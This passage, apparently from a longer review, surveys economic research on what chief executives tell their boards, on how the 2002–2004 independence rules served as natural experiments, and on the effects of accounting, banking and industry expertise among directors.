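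This conclusion about friendly boards holds only if the directors cannot commit in advance to how much they will invest after each possible report. If they can, they can set those amounts so that the chief executive has no reason to lie, and the best board is then unbiased or antagonistic. An unbiased board is also best if the chief executive's bias is very small, because he or she will tell the truth anyway, or very large, because getting the truth would cost shareholders too much.

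Executives can also affect how much the board needs them. Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, let the chief executive choose how complex a project is. In their model, the chief executive knows much more than the board about a complex project. As this gap grows, a board that keeps the decision for itself must rely on vaguer reports. At some point the board does better to let the chief executive decide, despite the chief executive's bias.

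A chief executive who would otherwise lose the decision can therefore keep it by choosing a project that is just complex enough. In one numerical example, shareholders would take the decision away once the chief executive's bias exceeded 0.17. If the chief executive could widen the range of his or her private information from 2 to 3.5, he or she could keep the decision up to a bias of 0.97. The chief executive does not hide documents or mislead directors in this model. The board gives up the decision willingly and is right to do so, given the project in front of it.

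Shareholders can defend themselves by appointing the board first and filling it mostly with advisers, directors who are good at discovering things that the chief executive does not know. Such a board has more to contribute and will want to make the decision itself, so the chief executive has little reason to choose a complex project. A board of mostly monitors has less information of its own and is more willing to delegate the decision. Baldenius and colleagues found that in some cases a chief executive would choose even more monitors than the shareholders would, preferring to make the decision under close watch rather than leave it to a better-informed board.

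This finding contradicts the usual advice to strengthen monitoring where executives are least trustworthy. But it depends on the assumption that a board of fixed size must give up advisers to gain monitors. The model does not account for directors who are good at both jobs, as a director with technical knowledge may be.

### Asking directors

The models predict that directors whom the chief executive uses as advisers should be better informed than those who mainly monitor. Researchers can check this by asking directors. In 2006, Adams sent a questionnaire to all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of listed companies in Sweden, and 502 board members and 126 chief executives replied. Sweden was convenient because official registers identify all directors, so Adams could check whether those who replied differed from those who did not.

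Directors thought of a recent strategic decision and rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Their average rating was 4.8 for the statement that management had given them sufficient information. They agreed moderately, at 3.96, that the chief executive often asked for their advice. Agreement averaged only 2.5 for the statement that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy.

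Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice were more likely to say they had enough information. Those who felt well informed were more likely to have held a strong view about the decision and to have voiced it. Directors whose main job was in the company's own industry should find its reports easiest to understand, but among them, those who mainly monitored felt less well informed. Directors who were friends with the chief executive tended to see their role as more advisory.

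These results fit the theory, but they are a weak test of it. A chief executive may seek advice from directors who already know the business, in which case being informed leads to advising, not the reverse. Directors on good terms with the chief executive may also feel well informed without being so, because people cannot report on facts they have never heard of. Directors and chief executives even disagreed about who made the decisions. The directors ranked the board first and management last, while the chief executives ranked themselves first.

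Adams describes a study by Schmidt (2008) that avoids the problem of self-report by looking at takeovers. When a company particularly needed advice, for instance because it was buying a firm in another industry, its returns were higher if its directors had social ties to the chief executive. This too is only a correlation. The independence rules of 2002 and 2003 later gave researchers a natural experiment, which is a better test.

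### Reports designed to win approval

In the models so far, the chief executive has information and chooses how much of it to pass on. But chief executives often also decide what information is produced. They commission the market survey, pick the engineers who inspect a site, and set the standard a proposal must meet to be described as sound in the board papers. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed how much influence this gives someone who never lies. Their example was a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a suspect, and it is easy to adapt to a board.

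Suppose 30 of every 100 proposals are good and the rest are bad. The board gains as much from a good proposal as it loses from a bad one, so it approves any proposal that is at least 50% likely to be good. The chief executive wants every proposal approved. The board would reject them all if it had no report, because each has only a 30% chance of being good, but it would approve the 30 good ones if a report always identified them.

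The chief executive can do better with a less exact test. Let it pass all the good proposals and a share x of the bad ones. Of those that pass, the proportion that are good is

30 / (30 + 70x)

Of 100 proposals, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The test passes all the good ones and 3/7 of the bad ones, so 30 good and 30 bad proposals pass and the other 40 fail. A director who reads that a proposal has passed can correctly work out that it has an even chance of being good, and approves it. The chief executive wins approval for 60 proposals, twice as many as with a perfect test, which would pass only the 30 good ones.

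Every report in this example is true, and the directors know exactly how the test works. They draw the right conclusion each time and still approve 30 bad proposals. The losses from these cancel the gains from the 30 good ones, so the directors would have done equally well by rejecting every proposal unread. The chief executive chose a test that would never produce the facts the board most needed, so nobody had to remove them on the way up, which is how reporting is usually filtered.

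A stricter board gets a more accurate test. If the directors approved only proposals with at least a 75% chance of being good, the chief executive could let only 10 bad ones through with the 30 good ones, so three quarters of the 40 approved proposals would be good.

*How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2021) applied this reasoning to a chief executive who wants to build an empire and a board that is short of time. After reading the report, the directors may investigate further, but removing more uncertainty takes more effort. Gregor and Michaeli call them rationally inattentive, meaning they ignore information when finding it would take more effort than it is worth.

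This model has three kinds of project. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a disastrous project loses $50 million, a mediocre one loses $10 million and a good one earns $20 million, while the chief executive gets a private benefit of $15 million from any project. That benefit outweighs the loss on a mediocre project but not on a disastrous one, so the chief executive wants to pursue both mediocre and good projects. The best report for the chief executive identifies disastrous projects precisely, because the board also wants to reject them, but groups some or all of the mediocre projects with the good ones. As a result, the board never rejects a good project but approves some that destroy value.

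The chief executive also has to discourage the directors from investigating, because he or she cannot control what they would find. The report must therefore contain more information than the board would need just to approve. In the example of the 100 proposals, suppose the directors would investigate a proposal unless the report showed at least a 75% chance that it was good. The chief executive would design the test to reach exactly 75%, and the directors would approve 40 proposals. Busier directors might accept 60%, and they would approve 50 proposals, 20 of them bad. Directors therefore benefit from being able to investigate, even though they never do.

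Gregor and Michaeli reach the opposite conclusion from Adams and Ferreira. In their model, a less friendly board receives a more informative report because it is harder to persuade. It approves fewer projects and earns a higher return on them. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive already has the facts, benefits from the board's advice and can keep control by saying nothing. In Gregor and Michaeli's, the board has no advice to give and rejects any proposal that comes without convincing evidence. Board independence may therefore reduce what directors hear about the company in general but improve the evidence they receive for proposals that need their approval.

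Even in the later model, shareholders cannot make the board as unfriendly as they like. Directors who dislike the chief executive's projects gain less from approving them and may prefer to serve elsewhere. Where investigation is very hard, as it is for directors with several other board seats or in young industries with few outside sources, shareholders are more likely to end up with a friendly board. A second test that the chief executive did not design would help in either case by making investigation easier.

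In the model, the chief executive has great freedom to choose a test but must disclose its result truthfully. Gregor and Michaeli defend the disclosure assumption by arguing that evidence for large projects remains in the company, where others can check it, and that executives who mislead their boards risk serious legal charges, such as those a former chief executive of the retailer Kmart faced. They also argue that hiding an unfavourable result would not work, because the directors would infer from a missing report that the news was bad. But directors can draw that inference only if they know about the test. A chief executive who controls the agenda may be able to order a study, see a disappointing result and drop the matter before the board learns of the study.

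## 2002 to 2014: new independence rules put the theory to the test

Economists' models differed on what a chief executive would tell an independent board, but most implied that outside directors do less good at a company they cannot easily understand. Researchers could test this after American lawmakers and stock exchanges forced some companies, but not others, to change their boards.

### What the rules required

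Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its main requirement for boards was that the audit committee contain only independent directors, who could take no fee from the company except for their work as directors.

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq went further and required a majority of the whole board to be independent. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) give the timetable in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, asked the exchanges for stricter standards in February 2002 and approved their proposals in November 2003. Most companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004 or by the end of that October, whichever came first. The rules exempted foreign companies and "controlled" companies,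 in which one person or group held more than half of the votes.

About 30% of the companies that Armstrong and colleagues studied lacked a majority of independent directors in 2000. At these companies, the average share of independent directors rose from 40% to 58% by 2004, while at the others it rose only from 72% to 74%. Most of the companies that had to change made their boards larger. A typical one went from seven directors to eight by adding two independent directors and losing one who was not independent. A smaller group cut their boards from about ten directors to eight, mostly by removing executives and people with business ties to the company.

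The rules defined independence by financial and family ties. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, uses a lawsuit against directors of the software company Oracle to show how much this definition missed. The board had asked two Stanford professors to decide whether the suit should go ahead. One defendant was another Stanford professor, who had taught one of the two. A second defendant had steered millions of dollars in donations to the university, and a third, Oracle's chief executive, had given it millions and was considering giving more. The court doubted that the two professors could be impartial, but they would have passed the New York Stock Exchange's specific tests of independence.

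Tung also describes research by Hwang and Kim on 100 of the largest American companies. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared, for example, a university, military service or a home region. Formally independent directors with such ties were weaker monitors, judging by executives' pay and dismissals. The new rules changed which directors companies could count as independent, but some who qualified were probably friendlier to the chief executive than the label suggests.

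### How the experiment worked

Before 2002, researchers had repeatedly looked for a link between independent directors and company results but found no solid evidence of one. Because companies choose their own boards, a simple comparison could not show whether independent directors affected results. The new rules helped researchers address this problem, because a company whose board in 2000 would not have met them had to change it whether or not the company's circumstances called for it.

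Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used this to estimate how outside directors affect company performance. They followed about a thousand large American companies from 2000 to 2005. The treated group was the roughly one-third of companies whose audit committee was not fully independent in 2000, two years before the Act. The rest were the comparison group.

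Many companies in both groups added outside directors during those years, some for reasons unrelated to the rules. Duchin and colleagues therefore used only the part of the change that a company's earlier non-compliance could predict. Economists call a variable used this way, here earlier non-compliance, an instrument. It must affect the make-up of the board, and it must affect the outcome only through that make-up.

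A simple case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the share of outside directors rises by 15 percentage points at the treated companies and by 5 at the others. Return on assets rises by 0.5 points at the treated companies and by 0.3 at the others. The estimate is then

effect of outside directors = (0.5 − 0.3) / (15 − 5) = 0.02

which means that ten more points of outside directors raise the return on assets by 0.2 points. The five-point drift that both groups share drops out.

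The theory predicts that this effect depends on information cost, so Duchin and colleagues let the effect vary with it:

change in performance = (β + γC) × change in the share of outside directors + other factors

Here C is the company's information cost. If β is positive and γ is negative, outside directors help where C is low and do harm where it is high. The effect changes sign at C = −β/γ. Suppose β is 0.6 and γ is −0.3. More outside directors would then add 0.3 at a company where C is 1, make no difference where C is 2, and subtract 0.3 where C is 3. A researcher who ignored C and studied equal numbers of these three kinds of company would find an average effect of zero and report that outside directors do not matter.

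Nobody can observe directly what it costs a director to understand a company. Duchin and colleagues took stock analysts as a stand-in, since analysts also study companies from outside. They used three measures:

- the number of analysts who publish forecasts of the company's earnings (more analysts, cheaper information)
- the forecast error, or how far the average forecast missed the actual figure
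- the forecast spread, or how far the analysts disagreed with one another

They also combined the three measures into an index. Fifteen analysts might follow a supermarket chain, all forecasting quarterly earnings of between $1.00 and $1.04 a share, and the chain might report $1.03. Three analysts might follow a medical start-up and forecast $0.20, $0.60 and $1.00, and the start-up might report $0.10. The start-up is harder to understand on all three measures because fewer analysts follow it, their forecasts vary more, and those forecasts are less accurate.

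### Gains at some companies, losses at others

Duchin and colleagues found that when companies had to add outside directors, performance improved where information was easy for outsiders to get and worsened where it was hard to get. These effects offset each other, so there was no clear effect across all companies. The researchers measured performance by return on assets, Tobin's Q and stock returns.

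This result fits Harris and Raviv's model, in which outsiders who control a board must guess what the insiders know. It fits Adams and Ferreira's model equally well, since a chief executive who withholds information does the most harm when directors have no other source. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because its data cover companies' results but not what executives told their boards.

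Duchin and colleagues also found that companies chose their boards as if they understood this pattern, with fewer outsiders where information was harder for them to get. But a chief executive who just wanted a compliant board would choose in much the same way, because keeping outsiders away hurts the company, and therefore an executive who owns shares, most where outsiders would be useful. Better evidence about motives comes from the companies that gained when the law made them add outsiders. Their boards had evidently had too few outsiders for the shareholders' good. The companies that lost may have had the right boards before, and the uniform rule harmed them.

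### What analysts can and cannot stand for

The result depends on analysts' forecasts being a fair guide to what a director can learn. They probably are in one respect, because a business that full-time analysts struggle to understand will most likely also confuse a director who visits seven times a year.

But directors and analysts have different sources. A director receives board papers and can question the finance chief, whereas an analyst works largely from published figures. A company might be secretive with the market and frank with its board, or the reverse. Forecast errors also reflect both inside information and uncertainty that managers share. A copper mine's profits swing with the price of copper, which the mine's managers can't predict either. Analysts will miss by a wide margin, which will make it look as if the executives have inside information when they are guessing too. Counting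 analysts avoids that problem, but analysts prefer large companies, so the count partly reflects company size.

The forecasts also cover only the next earnings figure, so a railway with steady profits and a dozen analysts would count as easy to understand even if no outsider could tell whether its signalling was safe.

### Were the companies comparable?

A natural experiment needs two groups that would have developed alike if the law had not changed. But in Armstrong and colleagues' data, the companies that fell short of the majority rule were smaller and younger than the rest, and their share prices moved more. Their officers and directors owned 20% of the shares on average, against 10.5% at the other companies. The period also began in 2000, at the end of a boom in technology shares, so a young company with few outside directors might have done badly over those five years under any board.

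Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, searched two large sets of finance and accounting research for studies that relied on this kind of legal shock and re-examined three of the strongest, including that of Duchin and colleagues. To make the comparison fairer, they kept only treated and untreated companies that were similar before the law changed. Among these, earlier non-compliance no longer predicted a significant change in the board, so they judged the instrument unusable. They also found that the groups had already been following different trends before the law changed, either in their results or in other important characteristics.

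One likely reason for the weakness is that a company could satisfy the Sarbanes-Oxley rule without appointing a new director. If a board had six independent directors, and two of them sat on the audit committee with the company's own lawyer, it could comply by replacing the lawyer on the committee with one of the other four. The membership of the full board would not change.

Duchin and colleagues posted comments on an earlier draft of this critique in 2015. The published version of *The Trouble with Instruments* cites those comments but still rejects their instrument. Their conclusion that outsiders harm companies they cannot understand could still be true, but the experiment can no longer establish it by itself. The theory is plausible and a pattern in the data fits it, but this falls well short of proof.

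### Companies can make themselves easier to understand

Duchin and colleagues treated information cost as a fixed feature of a company, like its industry. Armstrong, Core and Guay suspected that companies partly chose it. A company that must recruit independent directors might disclose more, either to attract them or because they insist on it once appointed. Or executives who have lost control of the board might disclose less.

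To find out, Armstrong and colleagues calculated how large a change the majority rule forced on each company. A board of five with two independent directors needs one more, which is 20% of its seats. A board of twenty with eight independent directors needs three more, or 15%. They then asked whether companies that had to change more also became more transparent between 2000 and 2004.

Their main measure came from share trading. A dealer might buy a share at $19.95 and sell it at $20.05. Part of that ten-cent gap covers the dealer's costs, and part protects against customers who know something the dealer doesn't. The second part widens when some investors are much better informed than others, and researchers can estimate it from the record of trades. It fell as boards became more independent. For the average forced increase of 18 percentage points, the estimated change was

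exp(−0.361 × 0.18) − 1 ≈ −0.063

or a fall of about 6%. Managers at these companies also published earnings forecasts more often, and more analysts followed them. The quality of the accounts, by the measure Armstrong and colleagues used, did not change significantly.

This study relies on the same wave of regulation, so it is open to the same objection, and Atanasov and Black say that the problems they found extend to other work on these rules. Armstrong and colleagues partly answered the objection by pairing 328 controlled companies, which had to obey the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but were exempt from the exchanges' majority rule, with similar companies that had to obey both. If the Act or the mood after Enron had caused the change, both companies in each pair should have become more transparent by the same amount. The companies under the majority rule saw a larger fall in the trading measure and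 larger rises in the number of analysts and in how closely those analysts agreed. The remaining measures moved the same way, but not by enough to rule out chance. A company with a dominant owner is still a poor comparison for one without, however carefully researchers match their size and industry.

*The Effect of Board Independence on Information Asymmetry* (Goh, Lee and colleagues, 2016) adds support without relying on the 2003 rules. It predicts a board's independence from its directors' seats on other, more independent boards and from the number of outside directors available in the company's home state. Neither instrument is perfect, as a state with many directors may differ from others in many ways. But the result was similar, in that companies with more independent boards had smaller differences in knowledge among their investors. Part of this effect ran through published forecasts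 and analyst coverage. Analysts accounted for more than half of that part, and for nearly all of it on some measures.

That finding complicates Duchin and colleagues' use of analyst numbers to measure how hard a company is to understand. If independent directors attract analysts, the number of analysts partly depends on the board's make-up, and a company that looks hard to understand may look easier a few years after its board changes.

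At companies that complied late, some of the improvement came before the new majority of independent directors was in place, perhaps because good candidates would not join the board of a company they knew too little about. Armstrong and colleagues treat this timing as tentative evidence, since companies chose when to comply. The effect on managers' forecasts was weaker where insiders owned at least 20% of the shares, and where the current chief executive had been in office when most of the independent directors joined. Executives with more control over the company apparently had less need to satisfy the new directors. Companies that were inherently harder to understand improved somewhat less on a few measures, but the evidence for this was weak.

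These findings concern what investors knew, not what directors knew, but Armstrong and colleagues argue that the two are connected. Executives choose what to tell directors in private, but a false public statement can lead to lawsuits and regulatory action, and analysts and journalists will scrutinize it. A director can therefore trust an internal budget more if management has published a forecast based on the same figures. The distinction between private and public disclosure also removes an apparent conflict with Adams and Ferreira's model, because a chief executive may tell an independent board less in private while the directors press for more in public. The improvement was modest, though, and a better earnings forecast is little help to a director who wants to know about something that does not show up in earnings.

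### The price of close monitoring

The rules also changed how directors spent their time. Only independent directors could sit on the audit committee, and the exchanges introduced independence requirements for the pay and nomination committees, so a small number of people had to share a lot of committee work. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the proportion of independent directors sitting on several committees rose from 48% in 2000 to 61% in 2011.

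In *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2010) examined the effects of this between 1998 and 2006 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms. They called a board monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees (audit, compensation and nominating).

These boards were better monitors. They were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, they awarded less excess pay, and their companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. But their companies also made worse acquisitions, took longer to complete them, spent less on research and obtained weaker patents. Tobin's Q was lower at these companies, which suggests investors thought the losses outweighed the gains, and the gap was widest at companies that most needed advice.

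Faleye and colleagues attribute the drop in innovation to the chief executive's fear of dismissal. Research projects often fail, and an executive who expects to be fired for a failure will prefer safe, routine work. The same fear could make an executive tell the board less, as Adams and Ferreira assumed, but the study did not measure how much directors were told. Another possible explanation is that directors who serve on two committees have less time for strategy. Companies also choose who sits on each committee, and a firm whose acquisitions have gone badly may well give its directors more oversight work afterwards. In that case, the heavy oversight work would be partly a response to bad deals rather than a cause of them.

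Committee work also takes place away from the people who know the company best. In an early draft using data from 1996 to 2010, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015) estimated that committees carried out 36% of board activity before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 47% after it. Directors gained more of the private discussion that Lorsch and MacIver had found missing in the 1980s, but with fewer insiders present to correct a mistaken impression or mention a problem that was not in the meeting papers. The draft reported no sign that the shift had made companies more valuable.

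## 2003 to 2026: what expertise on the board has been shown to change

The independence rules covered directors' ties to a company but did not address whether they could understand it. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addressed that separately. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies disclose whether their audit committee had a financial expert. Researchers have since studied what such a director changes. Most of their work concerns expertise in accounting, banking or a particular industry, and boards and their advisers are now debating a similar question about AI.

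### What counts as a financial expert

The final rule of the SEC (2003), *Disclosure Required by Sections 406 and 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, does not oblige a company to have an expert. The company must either name one and say whether that person is independent of management, or explain why it has none. An expert needs all of the following:

- an understanding of accounting principles and financial statements
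- the ability to judge how those principles apply to estimates, reserves and accruals (amounts recorded before the cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for)
- experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating accounts about as complex as the company's own, or of actively supervising people who do
- an understanding of internal controls over financial reporting
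- an understanding of what an audit committee does

The SEC had first proposed a narrower definition that mainly covered people who had prepared or audited accounts themselves. It drew more comments than any other part of the proposals, and most commenters thought it too strict. Small companies expected to have trouble finding anyone who qualified. Commenters also feared that in industries with unusual accounting, such as insurance, the few qualified people would have ties to a competitor. The SEC widened the definition to include investment bankers, venture investors, financial analysts and executives who had closely supervised a finance chief. It reasoned that such people were used to questioning accounts, and that committee members need "both the ability and the determination to ask the right questions".

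Some companies wanted to count several directors as the expert if together they had all the required attributes. The SEC refused because Congress had asked for at least one member who was an expert. It accepted that a named expert might attract lawsuits and that this could deter good candidates. The rule therefore states that naming a director as the expert does not add to that director's legal duties or reduce anyone else's.

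### Accounting experts and misreporting

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, tested the narrow definition of financial expertise against the wide one. They measured companies' abnormal returns over the three days around the announcements that 702 outside directors were joining audit committees, all before the Act came into force. Share prices rose on average when the new member was an accounting expert, but did not react when the new member was a financial expert only under the wider definition. The rise was concentrated in companies that were already relatively well governed, perhaps because an expert can achieve little if the rest of the board ignores their advice.

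*Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* also found a positive reaction to financial experts in 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001, most of them by small Nasdaq companies. Both results show what investors expected, not what the directors later did. Investors may also have taken the appointment of an accountant as a sign that the company had nothing to hide, in which case the share price would have risen even if the accountant did nothing to improve oversight.

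Other researchers looked at the accounts themselves, usually by measuring abnormal accruals, the part of a company's accruals that its ordinary business does not explain. Large abnormal accruals suggest that managers have moved profit from one year to another. *Audit Committee Financial Experts* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and finds that companies with financial experts on the audit committee tend to have smaller abnormal accruals, fewer weaknesses in internal controls and a shorter delay between discovering a misstatement and announcing it. *The Accounting Financial Expertise of the Audit Committee Chair and Oversight Effectiveness*, a summary from the American Accounting Association, reports less manipulation of earnings when the committee's chair is the accounting expert.

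Shifting profit between years is common and often legal. Fraud is a harder test of a board, because the executives responsible hide it from the directors. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) cites three earlier studies of companies with fraudulent or restated accounts, with samples of 44, 87 and 159 companies. All three found that such accounts were less common where the audit committee had financial experts. But the samples came from before the Act, when companies were freer to choose who sat on the committee.

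Badolato and colleagues examined 29,074 company-years (one company observed for one year) from 2001 to 2008. They measured expertise as the share of audit committee members whose biographies mentioned accounting work, supervision of accounts or a career in finance. They counted a company-year as having an irregularity if it was covered by a settled shareholder lawsuit over accounting violations or by a government case alleging deliberate misconduct. Irregularities occurred in 2.8% of company-years.

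Expertise deterred irregularities only when the committee also had high status relative to the chief executive and finance chief. A committee counted as high-status if it outranked management by more than the median margin on all three measures: seats on other public boards, seats on private boards, and degrees from elite universities. Companies with high-status committees had 5 to 13 fewer irregularities per thousand company-years, against an average of 28.

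Badolato and colleagues explain this by what executives expect to happen if someone finds them out. A committee of their peers might confront them, whereas people of lower standing tend to defer. The case of Waste Management shows that knowledge can achieve little without a willingness to confront executives. Its auditors at Arthur Andersen detected numerous misstatements in the accounts but could not persuade the company to correct them.

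The disclosure rule may have made this problem worse. From 2001 to 2008 the number of experts on audit committees rose every year, while the committees' status relative to management fell. Companies recruited retired auditors and finance chiefs they would not have considered before. The share-price results showed that investors welcomed accountants, but when Badolato and colleagues separated the types of expertise, the one linked to fewer irregularities was experience supervising financial work, and again only on high-status committees.

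There was no sign that high-status directors simply avoid companies that look likely to cheat. A company's predicted risk of an irregularity was unrelated to the later change in its committee's relative status when members left. The combination of expertise and status made no difference to restatements caused by honest error, which fits the idea that such committees discourage cheating more than they catch mistakes. Similarly, in work that Ma and colleagues review, the benefit of financial experts shrinks as the chief executive's power grows, and experts with many other board seats are associated with worse reporting.

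### Bankers as directors

Under the SEC's broad definition, a banker can qualify as a company's financial expert. In *Financial Expertise of Directors*, Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2007) asked whose interests such a director serves. They followed 282 large non-financial American companies from 1988 to 2001 and sorted the outside directors by main occupation. Accountants made up 0.5% of directors. A commercial banker sat on the board in 27% of company-years.

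A company with no financial expert on its board typically invested 36 cents more for every extra dollar of cash its business generated. Adding a commercial banker cut this by 12 cents, or about a third, because the company could borrow more and depended less on its own cash. The extra loans went to companies that could already borrow easily and had poorer investment opportunities and lower profits, rather than to companies with good projects they could not otherwise pay for, where borrowing would help shareholders. The effect also depended on the director's own bank lending to the company, so the bank seems to have been the main beneficiary.

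Companies may invite a banker to join the board when they are already planning to borrow. To account for this, Güner and colleagues compared each company with itself before and after a banker joined or left. The effect became smaller but did not disappear. They also used a banking crisis in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which discouraged companies from appointing bank executives. A company that happened to fill many seats between 1976 and 1985 therefore still had fewer bankers on its board years later, for a reason unrelated to its later plans. The estimate based on this difference in timing again showed that bankers weakened the link between cash and investment, though with less statistical certainty. As a check, they tested the number of current directors appointed between 1966 and 1975, before the crisis, and found that it predicted nothing, as expected if the crisis was what mattered.

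The results for investment bankers, who earn fees from takeovers and share or bond issues, rest on weaker comparisons between companies. Companies with an investment banker on the board lost one percentage point more of their value in the five days around a takeover bid they made, and did worse over the following three years. Companies that plan to make acquisitions may recruit investment bankers, so the bankers may not have caused the bad deals. Financial experts made little measurable difference on matters where their employers had nothing at stake, such as the chief executive's pay.

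### Financial experts at banks before the crisis of 2008

Financial experts ought to be most useful on the boards of banks, because banks sell complicated products. After the crisis of 2007 and 2008, many commentators blamed bank directors for not understanding what their banks were doing. *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) covers American banks with more than $1 billion in assets, between 193 and 322 of them a year from 2003 to 2008. A financial expert was an independent director who worked in a financial firm, held a finance post in another company, taught a subject such as finance or economics, or invested professionally. By this definition, about a quarter of the banks had no financial expert, and JPMorgan Chase had two among its twelve independent directors at the start of the crisis.

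The banks' shares fell 40% on average in 2007 and 2008, and about five percentage points further at banks where the proportion of experts on the board was one standard deviation higher. This link disappeared in the full sample once the researchers controlled for how much each bank had lent against property and how it financed itself, but it remained among the larger half of the banks.

Before the crisis, banks with more experts on their boards took more risk. Their share prices swung more, and the larger banks among them held less capital to absorb losses. Shares in the banks with more experts also rose more in 2006.

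These directors may have understood the risks perfectly well. Suppose a bank has $5 million of its owners' money and $95 million of insured deposits, and a trade offers an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $25 million. On average the trade loses $2.5 million. But the owners can lose only their $5 million, and the deposit insurer pays the other $20 million. For them the trade is worth

(20 − 5) / 2 = $7.5 million

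A director who works for the shareholders has a reason to approve if they can do this calculation, but may hesitate if they cannot, which would be better for the depositors' insurer.

The published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), concludes that the experts supported greater risk before the crisis, consistent with shareholders' interests at the time. It rejects the alternative that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans. However, Minton and colleagues had no natural experiment, and too few directors changed for them to compare each bank with itself over time. They warned that banks inclined to take risks may have attracted the experts.

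Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found something similar at 200 German regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. More financial expertise on the supervisory board was associated with higher risk and no better performance. Cooperatives have members instead of stock-market investors, so the argument about shareholders fits them less well. Froneberg and colleagues suspect overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards. Whichever explanation is right, knowledge of finance did not make boards cautious. Directors must want to avoid a danger as well as be able to assess it, and some of the cost of a bank's risk-taking falls on people the board does not represent.

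### Directors who know the industry

American antitrust law bars companies from sharing directors with their competitors, so a steelmaker cannot recruit the obvious candidate, someone who runs another steelmaker. Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014), in *Board Expertise*, therefore studied directors who were executives or board members in industries that supply a company or buy from it. For a steelmaker, such a director might come from a mining group or a car manufacturer.

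*Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?* found that such directors were more common where a company knew less about its related industries and where it had more market power. Companies with these directors had higher value and better performance, especially where these information problems were worse. The directors also helped companies cope with industry shocks and shortened the time between paying suppliers and collecting money from customers. According to the paper, directors with current expertise in the company's own industry would be well suited to both monitoring and advising, which is why the legal bar on competitors matters.

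This is nearly the opposite of what Duchin and colleagues reported for outside directors in general, who seemed to harm companies that outsiders found hard to understand. The two findings are compatible if outsiders with relevant knowledge can learn about a company much more easily than outsiders without it. But Dass and colleagues studied what the company knew about its suppliers and customers, not how well outsiders understood the company.

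That difference matters for oversight because much of what these directors know is about the world outside the company. *Directors' Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* found that companies with more directors from related industries published more accurate forecasts, particularly in uncertain conditions. The pattern held even where those directors were unlikely to be monitoring management. A mining executive on the steelmaker's board can tell management where ore prices are heading, but may still not learn about a cracked furnace.

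*Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) bears more directly on oversight. It links industry expertise on the audit committee to less earnings manipulation, and on the pay committee to less excess pay for the chief executive. An accountant can check whether a provision for returned goods follows the rules, but it helps to have sold such goods to judge whether customers really return so few. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that audit committee members with both accounting and industry expertise do better than those who know only accounting.

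Boards with varied expertise do not always do better. *The Benefits of Focus vs. Heterogeneity* (Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja, 2009) found lower company value where directors' industry backgrounds differed more, and suggests that people with little in common find it harder to coordinate. The estimate combines the harm from this difficulty with any benefit of wider knowledge, so it shows only that the harm was larger on average. The paper describes the result as an association, not proof of cause. Since 2009, American companies have had to disclose which experience or skills led them to choose each director. Economists who used these disclosures to compare whole sets of skills also found better company performance where directors' skills overlapped more. Overlap is useful for oversight because nobody else on the board can check a lone specialist's judgement.

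The theoretical paper *Expertise, Structure, and Reputation of Corporate Boards* concludes that expertise can do harm even when directors share the shareholders' aims, and that shareholders should prefer directors who are biased against the manager, especially when those directors are highly expert. Adams and Ferreira's model implies that an expert could do harm because chief executives tell less to directors who are better able to overrule them. The studies of accounts and share prices do not test this explanation, because they did not record what executives told the experts.

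### Who gets counted as an expert

Researchers seldom test what directors know. They infer it from biographies, and the results depend on how they do so. Minton and colleagues counted bank directors with a background in finance, while another team measured directors' average years in banking and reached very different results about the same crisis. Minton and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the different definitions of expertise and to differences in the banks studied and the statistical controls used.

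The companies' own labels are no more reliable. Güner and colleagues cite a magazine's analysis of the hundred largest American companies after the SEC rule. At about 30% of them, the named expert was a banker or investor who evaluated accounts, an executive who had only supervised the finance department, or somebody with no discernible professional experience in finance. Other companies have qualified directors but do not name them for fear of lawsuits. Ma and colleagues conclude that the rule is more about appearance than substance.

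The larger difficulty is again that companies choose their own directors. Experts look more useful than they are if well-run companies attract them more easily, and less useful if companies hire them after a scandal.

The evidence that bankers change how companies borrow and invest stands up best to this objection, because it held both when companies were compared with themselves and in the test based on the earlier banking crisis. Directors' deaths provide another test, since a company does not choose when a director dies. Economists have used them to support the finding that investors value companies more highly when their outside directors have experience of the industry. The effect of accounting experts on fraud is supported by some sensible checks but by no comparable natural experiment. The finding about banks in the crisis is the most vulnerable to the objection, although it agrees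 with the evidence from the German cooperatives.

The better-designed studies suggest that directors' knowledge can change what a company does and what investors will pay for it. They offer less evidence that an expert helps a board discover what executives would rather hide.

### From accounts to technical hazards

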